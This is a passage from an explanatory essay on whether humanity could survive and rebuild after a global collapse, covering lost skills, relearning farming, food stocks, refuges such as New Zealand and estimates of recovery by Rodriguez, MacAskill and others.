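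Common skills are far less likely to be lost. Even a small country has hundreds of thousands of people who cook, sew or grow vegetables, many more than the model requires for any skill in the table.

### How the Polar Inuit got their kayaks back

The clearest recorded case of a small group losing important skills comes from north-west Greenland. The Polar Inuit, who probably numbered fewer than 200, apparently suffered an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. By custom, the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, so they also lost objects they could have copied.

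Explorers who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). According to Boyd and colleagues, the group could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few fish even though the streams were full of them. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that kept other Inuit warm.

The Polar Inuit remembered all three tools but could not make them. In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their new kayaks were wide, like those of Baffin Island, instead of slim like those of western Greenland. This is good evidence that they learned from the visitors and did not just recover an old design.

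For about 40 years, the Polar Inuit had no one to show them how to make bows and boats. The scarcity of wood in the far north may have made it harder to experiment, but wood was no more plentiful after the visitors came and taught them.

### Handbooks and leftover tools

Modern survivors would have several advantages over the Polar Inuit and Franklin's men, including survival guides. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studied whether humanity could survive a collapse, searched the bestselling *SAS Survival Handbook* for the facts that Henrich thought would have saved the lost explorers. She easily found almost all of them, and close substitutes for the few very specific ones that were missing.

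This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. Rodriguez knew from Henrich's book what had killed the explorers, so she knew what to look up, whereas Wills had no reason to suspect his nardoo. A reader can also find the right page on snares or seal holes and still fail, as Thwaites did with his treatise on iron.

The argument from leftover tools is stronger. Lighting a fire with sticks is difficult, but survivors would have matches and lighters. They would also have steel knives, plastic bottles, tarpaulins, wool socks, salt and thread, so they would not need to tan hides or carve needles from bone. Rodriguez guesses that perhaps 5 to 25 per cent of survivors with no experience of farming or foraging could meet their basic needs while they learned, though the time they would have depends on the grace period. She says her biggest uncertainty is whether she has underestimated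 how hard it is to live on basic knowledge alone.

People can also improvise surprisingly well with familiar parts. The podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) discusses how Bosnians cut off by war in the 1990s put car parts in rivers to generate electricity, and how prisoners of war built radios from scraps. They had grown up with electricity and radio, and some of them must have understood both quite well.

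### Knowing that it can be done

Survivors would also know that antibiotics, electric motors and radios are possible, and could study broken motors and radios. Rodriguez thinks this would greatly speed up recovery, which she guesses would take a couple of thousand years at most.

In 1609 Galileo heard that a Dutchman had made distant objects look closer with a tube and two lenses, and he soon built his own telescope. In the early nineteenth century, Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, saw that white Americans put speech on paper. He spent about twelve years inventing a script for Cherokee, which thousands of people learned within a few years.

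Porcelain took much longer to reproduce. Europeans had been buying Chinese porcelain in quantity since the sixteenth century, and rich collectors paid very high prices for it, but nobody in Europe could make true hard porcelain until about 1708, when a team in Saxony found the right clay and built a hot enough kiln. Knowing that something is possible helps most when the materials and simpler techniques are already available, as they were for Galileo, who could buy lenses from spectacle makers, and Sequoyah, who needed only something to write with.

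### Which techniques unlock others

The order in which people relearn skills is important. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the British scientist Lewis Dartnell set out a plan for rebuilding a technological society after a catastrophe. He looked for techniques that meet an immediate need and also make many other techniques possible.

| Technique | What it requires | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
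| Charcoal | Wood and a covered pit or kiln | Fires hot and clean enough to smelt metal |
| Lime | Limestone or seashells and a hot kiln | Mortar, better crops on acid soil, stronger alkalis |
| Soap | Fat and an alkali, such as one from wood ash | Fewer infections |
| Glass | Sand, soda, lime and a furnace | Lenses, microscopes and laboratory vessels |
| Lathe | Metal, which can be scrap, and a careful worker | Screws, axles and parts for other machines |

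A community that can burn lime can improve both its fields and its buildings, and is closer to making glass. A lathe is especially valuable because a skilled worker can use it to make parts for a better lathe.

Dartnell also thinks survivors could skip some stages their ancestors went through, for example by melting down scrap metal instead of mining ore. In one respect they would be worse off than people in 1750, because most of the easily reached coal and oil is already gone. That is one reason Dartnell gives so much attention to charcoal.

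The plan is sensible as a list of priorities, but nobody has tried to carry it out in full. It also assumes that enough people have enough spare food to spend time experimenting with kilns.

### How fast can beginners learn to farm?

The evidence on whether people can relearn farming comes from settlers, wartime recruits and farmers who moved, because no one seems to have run a direct test. Such a test would give city people land, seed and hand tools and measure their harvests for several years.

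About half of the 102 passengers who reached Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts, in 1620 died within a few months. Many of the colonists had worked in the cloth trade in the Netherlands. In the spring, a local man named Tisquantum, who spoke English, showed the survivors how to plant maize. One of them, Edward Winslow, wrote that year that the twenty acres of maize had done well and the barley fairly well, but that the peas were not worth gathering. The colonists' best crop that season was therefore an unfamiliar one that they had been taught to grow.

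During the Second World War, Britain's Women's Land Army gave many recruits about four weeks of training, or none, before sending them to farms. A large number came from towns and cities. By 1943 it had more than 80,000 members, who milked cows, drove tractors and brought in harvests. But farmers told them what to do each day, so their record shows how quickly beginners can become useful workers, not how quickly they can learn to run a farm.

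Experienced farmers' skills can become less useful when they move to unfamiliar land. Between 1979 and 1988, Indonesia's government resettled about two million people from Java and Bali on less crowded islands. The economist Samuel Bazzi and colleagues (2016) compared villages by how closely the soil and climate resembled the places their settlers had come from. A village one standard deviation higher on this measure grew about 20 per cent more rice per hectare, even a decade or two after the move. The loss was serious for settlers on less familiar land, even though they already knew how to farm.

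Beginners would probably lose more than that, and at low yields their food would fall by a larger percentage than their harvest, because some of the grain must be kept for seed. Medieval English farmers harvested about four grains of wheat for every grain they sowed. They had to keep one for seed, which left three to eat. A beginner who harvested half as much would have only one left to eat, or 67 per cent less food. If the expert harvested ten grains for each one sown, a beginner with half the yield would have 56 per cent less. Good seed and leftover fertiliser would therefore give beginners more margin for error by raising yields.

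Farming also takes a long time to learn by experience. A wheat farmer has to wait a year to correct a mistake that in a trade like baking could be corrected the next day. Neighbours can shorten the process by comparing results. The economists Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig (1995) found that Indian farmers earned more from the new kinds of wheat and rice introduced in the late 1960s as both they and their neighbours gained experience growing them.

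Growing vegetables is easier. Robert McDougall and colleagues (2019) found that the Australian urban gardens they studied produced nearly twice as much per square metre as commercial vegetable farms, but with large inputs of labour and purchased materials. Such gardens can prevent nutritional deficiencies, but, as in Havana, they provide few of the calories people need.

In 1975 the Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and forced their inhabitants to farm. The historian Ben Kiernan estimated that about 25 per cent of ethnic Khmer from the cities died over the next four years, compared with 15 per cent of rural Khmer whom the regime trusted. Rural Khmer whom the regime did not trust, and had also uprooted, died at the same rate as the city people. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that overwork, meagre rations and killing mattered much more than a lack of farming skill.

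### Why industry is harder to rebuild

A single family can relearn how to grow potatoes and feed itself with them, even if no one else relearns any skills. Most industrial skills are useless without other people's skills. In the podcast interview, Rodriguez observes that no single person knows how to run a power grid. The knowledge is spread across many workers and manuals.

She also argues that the most valuable knowledge tends to be the most widely held. For example, family doctors are far more common than brain surgeons, and a devastated society would need them more. She calculated that even if 99 per cent of people died, many chemists with doctorates would survive.

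That is reassuring about each speciality taken separately. But suppose a factory needs experts in 20 specialities, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. If each speciality began with 1,000 experts, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that every speciality has at least one survivor. If each began with 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,000. The survivors would also have to find one another, agree to work together and have enough food in the meantime.

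Dividing work can make replacements easier to train, though. When the United States built its Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War, most shipyard workers had never built a ship. Managers broke the job into small tasks, such as one kind of weld, that a newcomer could learn in weeks. The first ships took about 230 days each, and within two years the average was around 42. The economist Peter Thompson found that new equipment explained much of this improvement. The yards also relied on experienced shipbuilders to design the tasks and on steel mills that delivered on time.

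France had much more trouble after a shorter interruption. When work began at Flamanville, in Normandy, in 2007, France had not started building a nuclear power station for more than fifteen years. The reactor was due to open in 2012 but did not supply electricity until December 2024, and it cost about four times the original estimate. An official inquiry in 2019 partly blamed lost skills, including in welding. France had these problems even though it still had its engineering schools, its archives, dozens of working reactors and many of the people who had built them.

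## What if the systems everyone depends on failed worldwide?

France could spend seventeen years building one reactor at Flamanville because dozens of other reactors kept supplying electricity. If every country lost its power, transport and government at the same time, none could send food, spare parts or teachers to another. This has never happened, so researchers have to estimate the effects from crop models, rough inventories of supplies and much guesswork.

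### How everything could fail together

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) describes four events that might wreck electricity grids around the world. A nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere produces a pulse that damages electronics, and a single explosion could affect the whole mainland United States. A severe solar storm could do similar damage to large transformers. Hackers could attack many grids at once, or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19 could frighten power workers into staying at home. Manufacturers often build large transformers to order and need 12 to 24 months to make one, even when their own factories have power.

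It would still be hard to stop everything everywhere. Nuclear electromagnetic pulses and all but the largest solar storms affect particular regions. ALLFED (the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters), a research charity, summarises a model by Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger in which a war between the United States and Russia destroys 3 per cent of the world's industry. Broken supply chains could then reduce industrial output by 25 per cent. This roughly eightfold increase in damage supports Kemp's claim that dependence makes breakdowns larger, but three quarters of industrial output would remain.

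Sharing spare capacity can make total failure more likely. Rodriguez, who studied collapse, cites an experiment reported by the philosopher Adam Elga. Participants ran imaginary companies that each supplied power to ten cities, and chose how much spare capacity to pay for. Some could move surplus power between cities. In computer simulations, their companies were 35 times more likely than the others to fail in all ten cities at once.

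### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez defines a collapse of civilisation as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at the same time for more than six months. Her critical systems are industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. A system has failed if it produces little or none of its usual output. Nothing in recorded history comes close to meeting this definition.

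In her 2020 article, she considered three catastrophes that might cause such a collapse and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

| Killed at first | Left alive | Other damage | Her guess at how many would survive the aftermath | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Up to 10 million by foraging, or hundreds of millions by farming | Exceedingly unlikely |
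| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter, biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In all three cases, a large share of the survivors die afterwards, mainly because the Earth can't feed 4 billion people without industry unless farming goes very well. Rodriguez puts the carrying capacity, the number of people the planet could support indefinitely, at about 10 million for foragers and in the low billions for farmers without industry, with 3 billion as a high estimate. Even at 3 billion, another billion people would die in the first case.

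The figure for foragers is uncertain. A reader pointed out that one of her sources gives the actual population in about 8000 BC as 10 million, while another puts the possible number of foragers at 100 million. This hardly changes the outlook for today's population. Feeding 8 billion people by foraging would take 80 Earths at the higher figure and 800 at the lower one, so Kemp's "multiple planet Earths" is an understatement.

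Rodriguez doubts that the first catastrophe would cause a worldwide collapse, and one reader thought the idea made no sense. If half the population died, the survivors would need only half the food, and they could abandon the worst half of the farmland, oil wells and power stations. Farming is only about 5 per cent of the world economy, so millions of people could leave less essential jobs to help. Another reader replied that fear could cause a collapse even if the deaths did not. If a disease was killing half of those who caught it, power workers might refuse to come in, and he had looked into replacing them with soldiers, which did not seem feasible. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether essential workers keep turning up, and no past pandemic has tested that at anything like this death rate.

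Extinction is much harder to bring about than collapse because so few people would need to survive. Rodriguez thinks 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, could be enough to repopulate the world. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although some inherited diseases are more common among them.

If 800,000 survivors were scattered evenly in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez expects many would meet within a generation, at rivers, along roads or while scavenging in cities. Bands that avoided one another for decades out of fear of disease would be in more danger. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

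### How long would the leftovers last?

People who can't yet feed themselves would depend on the grace period. Its length is easy to estimate roughly, if survivors share the food and it doesn't spoil:

grace period = M × u / s

After a catastrophe, the world's food stocks would last the survivors M × u / s months, where M is the number of months the stocks would feed everyone alive today, u is the share of the stocks that survives, and s is the share of people who do. Moersdorf and colleagues put M at 4 to 7 months. If M is 5 months, the first catastrophe, which kills half of all people but destroys no food, leaves enough for 10 months (5 × 1 / 0.5). Rodriguez assumes that the second destroys 55 per cent of supplies, because roughly that share of people live in countries with nuclear weapons or in nuclear alliances. The remaining food would last 22 months. For the third, the formula gives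 almost 1,900 years, so the limit would be how long the food keeps, which Rodriguez thinks is between several years and a few decades.

If fewer people die at first, the survivors have less time to learn to farm. Ten months is barely enough for one harvest, and a beginner's first harvest is likely to be poor. But 4 billion survivors would include hundreds of millions of people who already farm, along with nearly every kind of specialist. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says that losing most people would make it harder to keep the skills needed for industry, but she thinks the trade-off mostly favours survival.

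Her figures for the grace period vary widely. In the article, she says stocks would support billions of people for several months to a year. In the interview, she says that grain shared among 4 billion survivors would last a week or two, and supermarket food less than a week. Neither figure includes livestock. The world has over a billion cattle. If each provided 200 kilograms of meat at 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, they could feed 4 billion people for about seven weeks, but eating them all would leave none to pull ploughs.

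Food would not be shared evenly either. People usually help one another after disasters, but Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize supplies when no help is coming. She expects the fighting to fade once there is enough food for those still alive. Readers of her article doubted that it would, since people also fight for revenge or because they fear their neighbours are about to attack. Continued fighting could take up the time survivors needed for planting.

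### Eight hundred groups

Rodriguez's best-known argument against extinction is a short calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

So even someone very pessimistic about each group should expect at least one to survive. But the result depends heavily on the number of groups. If the same 8 million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 per cent chance of failure, the chance of extinction would be 45 per cent. Rodriguez argues that 99 per cent is too pessimistic for a group that large, since only a few hundred of its members would have to survive.

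The calculation also depends on independence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of something that defeats every group, such as a winter too long for any of them to outlast. The chance of extinction becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0503, or about 5 per cent

| Groups | Each has a 90% chance of dying out | Each has a 99% chance | 99%, plus a 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Almost 0 | 0.03% | 5% |
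| 80 | 0.02% | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 93% |

With 800 groups, the common cause makes extinction more than 150 times as likely, and adding more groups would not help. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent, an invented number, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which quantity matters.

Rodriguez says that correlation would make her figures too low. She notes that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and that all survivors might suffer from similar shock and distrust. But she thinks independence is a fairly safe assumption after the worst catastrophe, because the groups would be far apart, travel little between them, and differ in their skills, leaders and immunity to disease. The assumption seems right for floods, epidemics and local wars, but would be wrong if only one region, such as part of Australia, remained habitable.

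Misjudging how hard it is to survive has the same effect as a common cause. If each group really has a 99.9 per cent chance of dying out instead of 99 per cent, the chance that all 800 do is 45 per cent. A one in ten chance of having made this mistake therefore implies an extinction risk of about 4.5 per cent, even if no single event could strike every group. Rodriguez's biggest uncertainty is whether people could live on basic knowledge alone, and if she is too optimistic about that, her estimates are too optimistic for nearly every group.

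### Farming without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much food the world could grow if it lost its electricity and, after a year, its fuel and fertiliser. They divided farmland into squares about nine kilometres across and compared yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. For each crop, they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + effects of climate and soil

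Because the equation uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects of different inputs multiply. On the most heavily supplied wheat land, losing all nitrogen reduces the yield by 45 per cent and losing all pesticides reduces it by 39 per cent. Losing both leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third of the original harvest.

In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their tractors, because the world's stocks slightly exceed a year of agricultural use. But they have only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser and no electric pumps for irrigation. From the second year, they rely on animals and manure.

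| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of its harvest, while Africa would lose about 26 per cent on average. The places with the most smallholders would therefore lose the smallest share of their food, though their yields are often already low.

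On average, these losses are less dire than they look. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, while animals eat 36 per cent and the rest goes to biofuel and other uses. If the harvest fell by 45 per cent and people ate everything that remained, they could have as much bread, rice and maize as before, though very little meat. But much of the surviving harvest would be far from the people who needed it. A German city could eat Brazilian soybeans only if somebody could ship them, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport still works.

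Actual losses would probably be larger than the equation predicts, because it compares farms that use few inputs with farms that use many and doesn't measure what happens when a farm loses its inputs. An Ethiopian farmer who uses no fertiliser has suitable seed, trained oxen and a lifetime of practice, while a French farmer who suddenly had no fertiliser might have none of these. Moersdorf and colleagues could not include seed varieties or farmers' knowledge because there were no good worldwide data, and they say that most of the missing factors would increase the losses. Maize is a particular worry, because most farmers buy hybrid seed every year and seed saved from those plants does poorly. An earlier estimate, which assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60 per cent. The equation also predicts that rice would grow better without pesticides, which suggests that some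 of its estimated effects of inputs are really differences between regions.

A shortage of trained draught animals would also limit farming. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one animal can work five hectares, so the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would need about 320 million. The world has more than four times that many cattle, but few of those in rich countries have ever pulled a plough. Cuba took most of a decade to more than double the number of oxen it had.

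A nuclear winter would make all this far harder. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) models a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and ends industry. Farmers with draught animals could plant winter wheat on more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. They would eventually grow enough to meet 80 per cent of the world's need for calories. But working animals would eat a quarter of the wheat, and without trade much of the rest would be in countries that already had enough, so the wheat would meet only 30 per cent of human needs, enough for about 2.4 billion people.

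ALLFED's other recent studies examine ways to improve on this. One found that moving cold-tolerant crops to suitable places could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Others examined seaweed farming, generating electricity from wood with modified car engines, and converting household ovens into wood stoves. Another found that frost could reach up to nine million kilometres of city water pipes, which supply more than two billion people. Many of these solutions need boats, seed shipments or workshops, so they would work much better if some trade and industry survived.

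Researchers have had few chances to check such models against real events. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* links the grid, fuel, transport, the internet and the workforce in one simulation, and validates it using Venezuela's severe blackouts of 2019, during which the country could still import food. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the reverse case, in which the United States loses all its crops and trade but keeps its factories and power stations. Specialists could then keep working and try to make food in other ways, which they could not do if industry failed.

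### Refuges

In a 2008 book chapter, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worried about extinction should prepare refuges. He began with the sizes of past disasters, which often follow a power law:

chance of a disaster that kills more than x people ∝ x^(−α)

For wars, α is about 0.4. A war ten times as deadly is therefore about 40 per cent as likely (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4), so each tenfold increase in size contributes about four times as many expected deaths as the one before. If this pattern continues beyond the wars on record, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. Hanson added that a specialised society could lose far more than the disaster itself destroyed, because each person's productivity depends on so many other people.

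He thought that a refuge might need only about a hundred people, but that ordinary city-dwellers would be a poor choice. Survivors might have to live by hunting and gathering, so he suggested filling the refuge with foragers and subsistence farmers, and rotating them with others who lived that way to keep their skills fresh. The proposal is odd, and it is hard to imagine anyone volunteering, but it gives more weight to the loss of generalist skills than most plans do.

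Whole islands are a more practical refuge. Boyd and Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, looked for island countries that could feed themselves through a nuclear winter. The Jerusalem Post lists New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the places where they expect survivors. These countries would survive in different ways. In Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, most people live in the countryside and many grow much of their own food. New Zealand is highly specialised, but it normally exports most of its food. In the most severe nuclear winter that Boyd and Wilson consider, New Zealand's yields fall by 61 per cent, which would still leave enough food for its 5 million people.

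Getting that food to people would be harder. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all of its petrol and diesel. It also imports most of its medicines and machinery, and many of the parts that keep its dairies and power stations running.

Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, worked out how one New Zealand city could feed itself with very little fuel. They chose Palmerston North because its population of 91,800 is close to the median for cities worldwide. They measured lawns, parks and sports fields from aerial photographs and calculated which crops would provide the most energy and protein. Gardens and parks could feed 20 per cent of the population. In a normal climate, another 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city could feed everyone else.

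The potatoes would need 118 litres of biodiesel per hectare, or about 134,500 litres in all. A hectare of canola (rapeseed) yields 1,228 litres, so 110 hectares would supply the fuel. All of this farmland would cover about a third of the area of the built-up city, so a shortage of land is not the problem.

The plan also relies on modern seed potatoes, fertiliser and protection from disease, all of which might be scarce. With them, each hectare feeds about 64 people. If yields fell to a third of that, the city would need about 3,400 hectares of potatoes and three times the fuel. Somebody would also have to refine the canola oil and repair the tractors. Depending so much on one crop is also risky, as Ireland's potato famine of the 1840s showed, though Palmerston North could grow others on more land. A dense city of ten million would have much less garden space per person and would have to bring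 food from much further away.

Islands that did well might also attract more people than they could feed. One of Rodriguez's readers suggested that ships with leftover fuel could carry large numbers of migrants to Oceania. An isolated New Zealand could run its existing machines for some time, but its 5 million people are too small a market to support every industry that makes parts for them.

### Would industry come back?

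A farming community on an island might survive for centuries without rebuilding anything like a modern economy, so the chance of recovery has to be judged separately from the chance of survival.

In a 2019 talk, the Swedish philosopher Karim Jebari gave a reason to doubt that survivors would industrialise again. Many societies invented farming independently after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors would do so again, but the industrial revolution happened only once. China and Bengal seemed to have most of the ingredients, including large manufacturing sectors, and still did not industrialise first, so Britain may have been lucky.

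In a rough draft on the same question, Rodriguez replies that we should expect to see only one independent case of industrialisation even if industry was likely to arise again. By the eighteenth century, ships were carrying goods and ideas around the world, so British methods reached other countries before those countries had time to invent their own. Farming, by contrast, spread slowly enough for several regions to discover it separately. The reply convincingly shows that the single case is weak evidence that industry was unlikely, but it does not show that industry was likely.

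Historians disagree about what Britain had that others lacked. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough, in which case Rome or Song China might have industrialised with better luck. Between 960 and 1127, Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but growth stalled by the middle of the thirteenth century. Others think abundant natural resources, often from colonies, were essential. A third group adds high wages, cheap coal and a culture that rewarded invention, which would make the right combination of conditions rarer.

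Rodriguez tried to put numbers on this uncertainty by treating the arrival of industry as a random event with a constant chance each year:

chance of industry within t years of farming = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Here m is the average wait for industry to arrive. If m is 10,000 years, industry has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within about 500 years and a 95 per cent chance of arriving within 30,000. In her pessimistic version, m is about 90,000 years. These figures apply to a history that starts afresh, with nobody aware that industry is possible.

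Survivors would start with much more than that. Rodriguez guesses that leftover tools, books and knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Steel would be plentiful. The world has roughly four tonnes of it in use for each person, so if 99 per cent of people died, every survivor would inherit about 400 tonnes. Even if nine tenths of it rusted away, 40 tonnes each would remain. Books would last for decades or longer if someone kept them dry. The main danger is that recovery takes longer than a lifetime, because by then everyone who had run a power station or a chemical plant would be dead.

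In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill recommends leaving the remaining surface coal in the ground as insurance, because survivors of a collapse could face a shortage of easily reached fossil fuels. There is still a good deal of it. In recent years one open-cast mine in Wyoming has produced roughly as much coal in a year as all of Britain did in about 1850, but it uses gigantic machines, and survivors would have to dig by hand or with small engines. Some Brazilian ironworks smelt millions of tonnes of iron a year with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations instead of coal, but the plantations need plenty of land and rain.

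Population size would also affect the speed of recovery, because a larger population supports more specialists. Rodriguez points out that a population growing by 2.2 per cent a year, the record for the world as a whole, would increase tenfold in about a century. Even at the roughly 1 per cent a year she suggests for farming societies, humanity would take only about 240 years to recover from losing 90 per cent of its people. Settler populations with plenty of empty land have sometimes grown faster than that. But the world's population grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year on average between Roman times and 1700, and at 0.1 per cent the same recovery would take 2,300 years.

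### How likely is recovery?

Three estimates have had the most influence.

| Source | What it estimates | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez's draft, written in 2019–20 | Regaining modern technology before a natural disaster causes extinction | 97–99.99% |
| 80,000 Hours, reporting Rodriguez | Eventual recovery after a nuclear winter kills 90–99.99% of people | About 90–97% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Recovery from an extreme collapse | 95% or more, but under 90% if easily reached fossil fuels are gone |

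The highest figures come from a very simple sum. Rodriguez thinks recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years. Humans and their close ancestors have survived natural dangers for about 870,000 years by her count, so she takes the chance of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000 per year:

chance of lasting T years = e^(−T/870,000)

The answer is 99.99 per cent for 100 years and about 96 per cent for 33,000, close to her lower figure. But the calculation assumes that people eventually rebuild industry rather than remain farmers indefinitely. The only risks it includes before then are asteroids and supervolcanoes, so it leaves out wars and engineered diseases.

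When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she had come to think lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was climate change. If the planet became so warm that farming was much harder, temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. By her formula, humanity would have about a 71 per cent chance of surviving for 300,000 years.

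These three estimates also come from one circle of colleagues, so together they give little more evidence than one would alone. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, a page of career advice, takes its figures from Rodriguez and adds that there has been so little research that "this could all be mistaken". A foundation that MacAskill led paid for Rodriguez's work, and he advised her on it. Lewis Dartnell supervised the work, and much of its material on rebuilding comes from his book. The field is also small, and ALLFED says that four of its ten most prolific authors are associated with the charity.

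In 2023, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whose conversations with Rodriguez shaped her draft, published a chapter on collapse and recovery. He distinguishes between whether humanity survives, whether it regains its technology and what kind of society follows. A world that regained electricity and medicine under a brutal dictatorship would count as a recovery in most of these estimates, but few people would consider it a good outcome.

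Kemp is much more pessimistic, partly because he thinks the weapons and damaged climate that caused a collapse would still be there while survivors tried to rebuild. In a 2021 paper with Carla Zoe Cremer, he criticised research on human extinction for depending too much on the values and assumptions of a narrow group.

Rodriguez's reasoning answers Kemp better on extinction than on recovery. Hundreds of millions of people already know how to farm, they live on every inhabited continent, and very few of them would have to survive to prevent extinction. Neither side has comparable evidence about recovery. Kemp's argument that the causes would persist is strongest for lasting climate change and weaker for a nuclear winter, which Rodriguez expects to end within about ten years.

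Even the parts of this subject that people could study have received little attention. Rodriguez says she spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive the first catastrophe without food, water and power systems, and one or two hours on whether they would fight. She suggested that someone take a survival guide and basic camping supplies and try to build a fire and gather an edible meal without preparation or help. She estimated that this experiment would take 3 to 30 hours.
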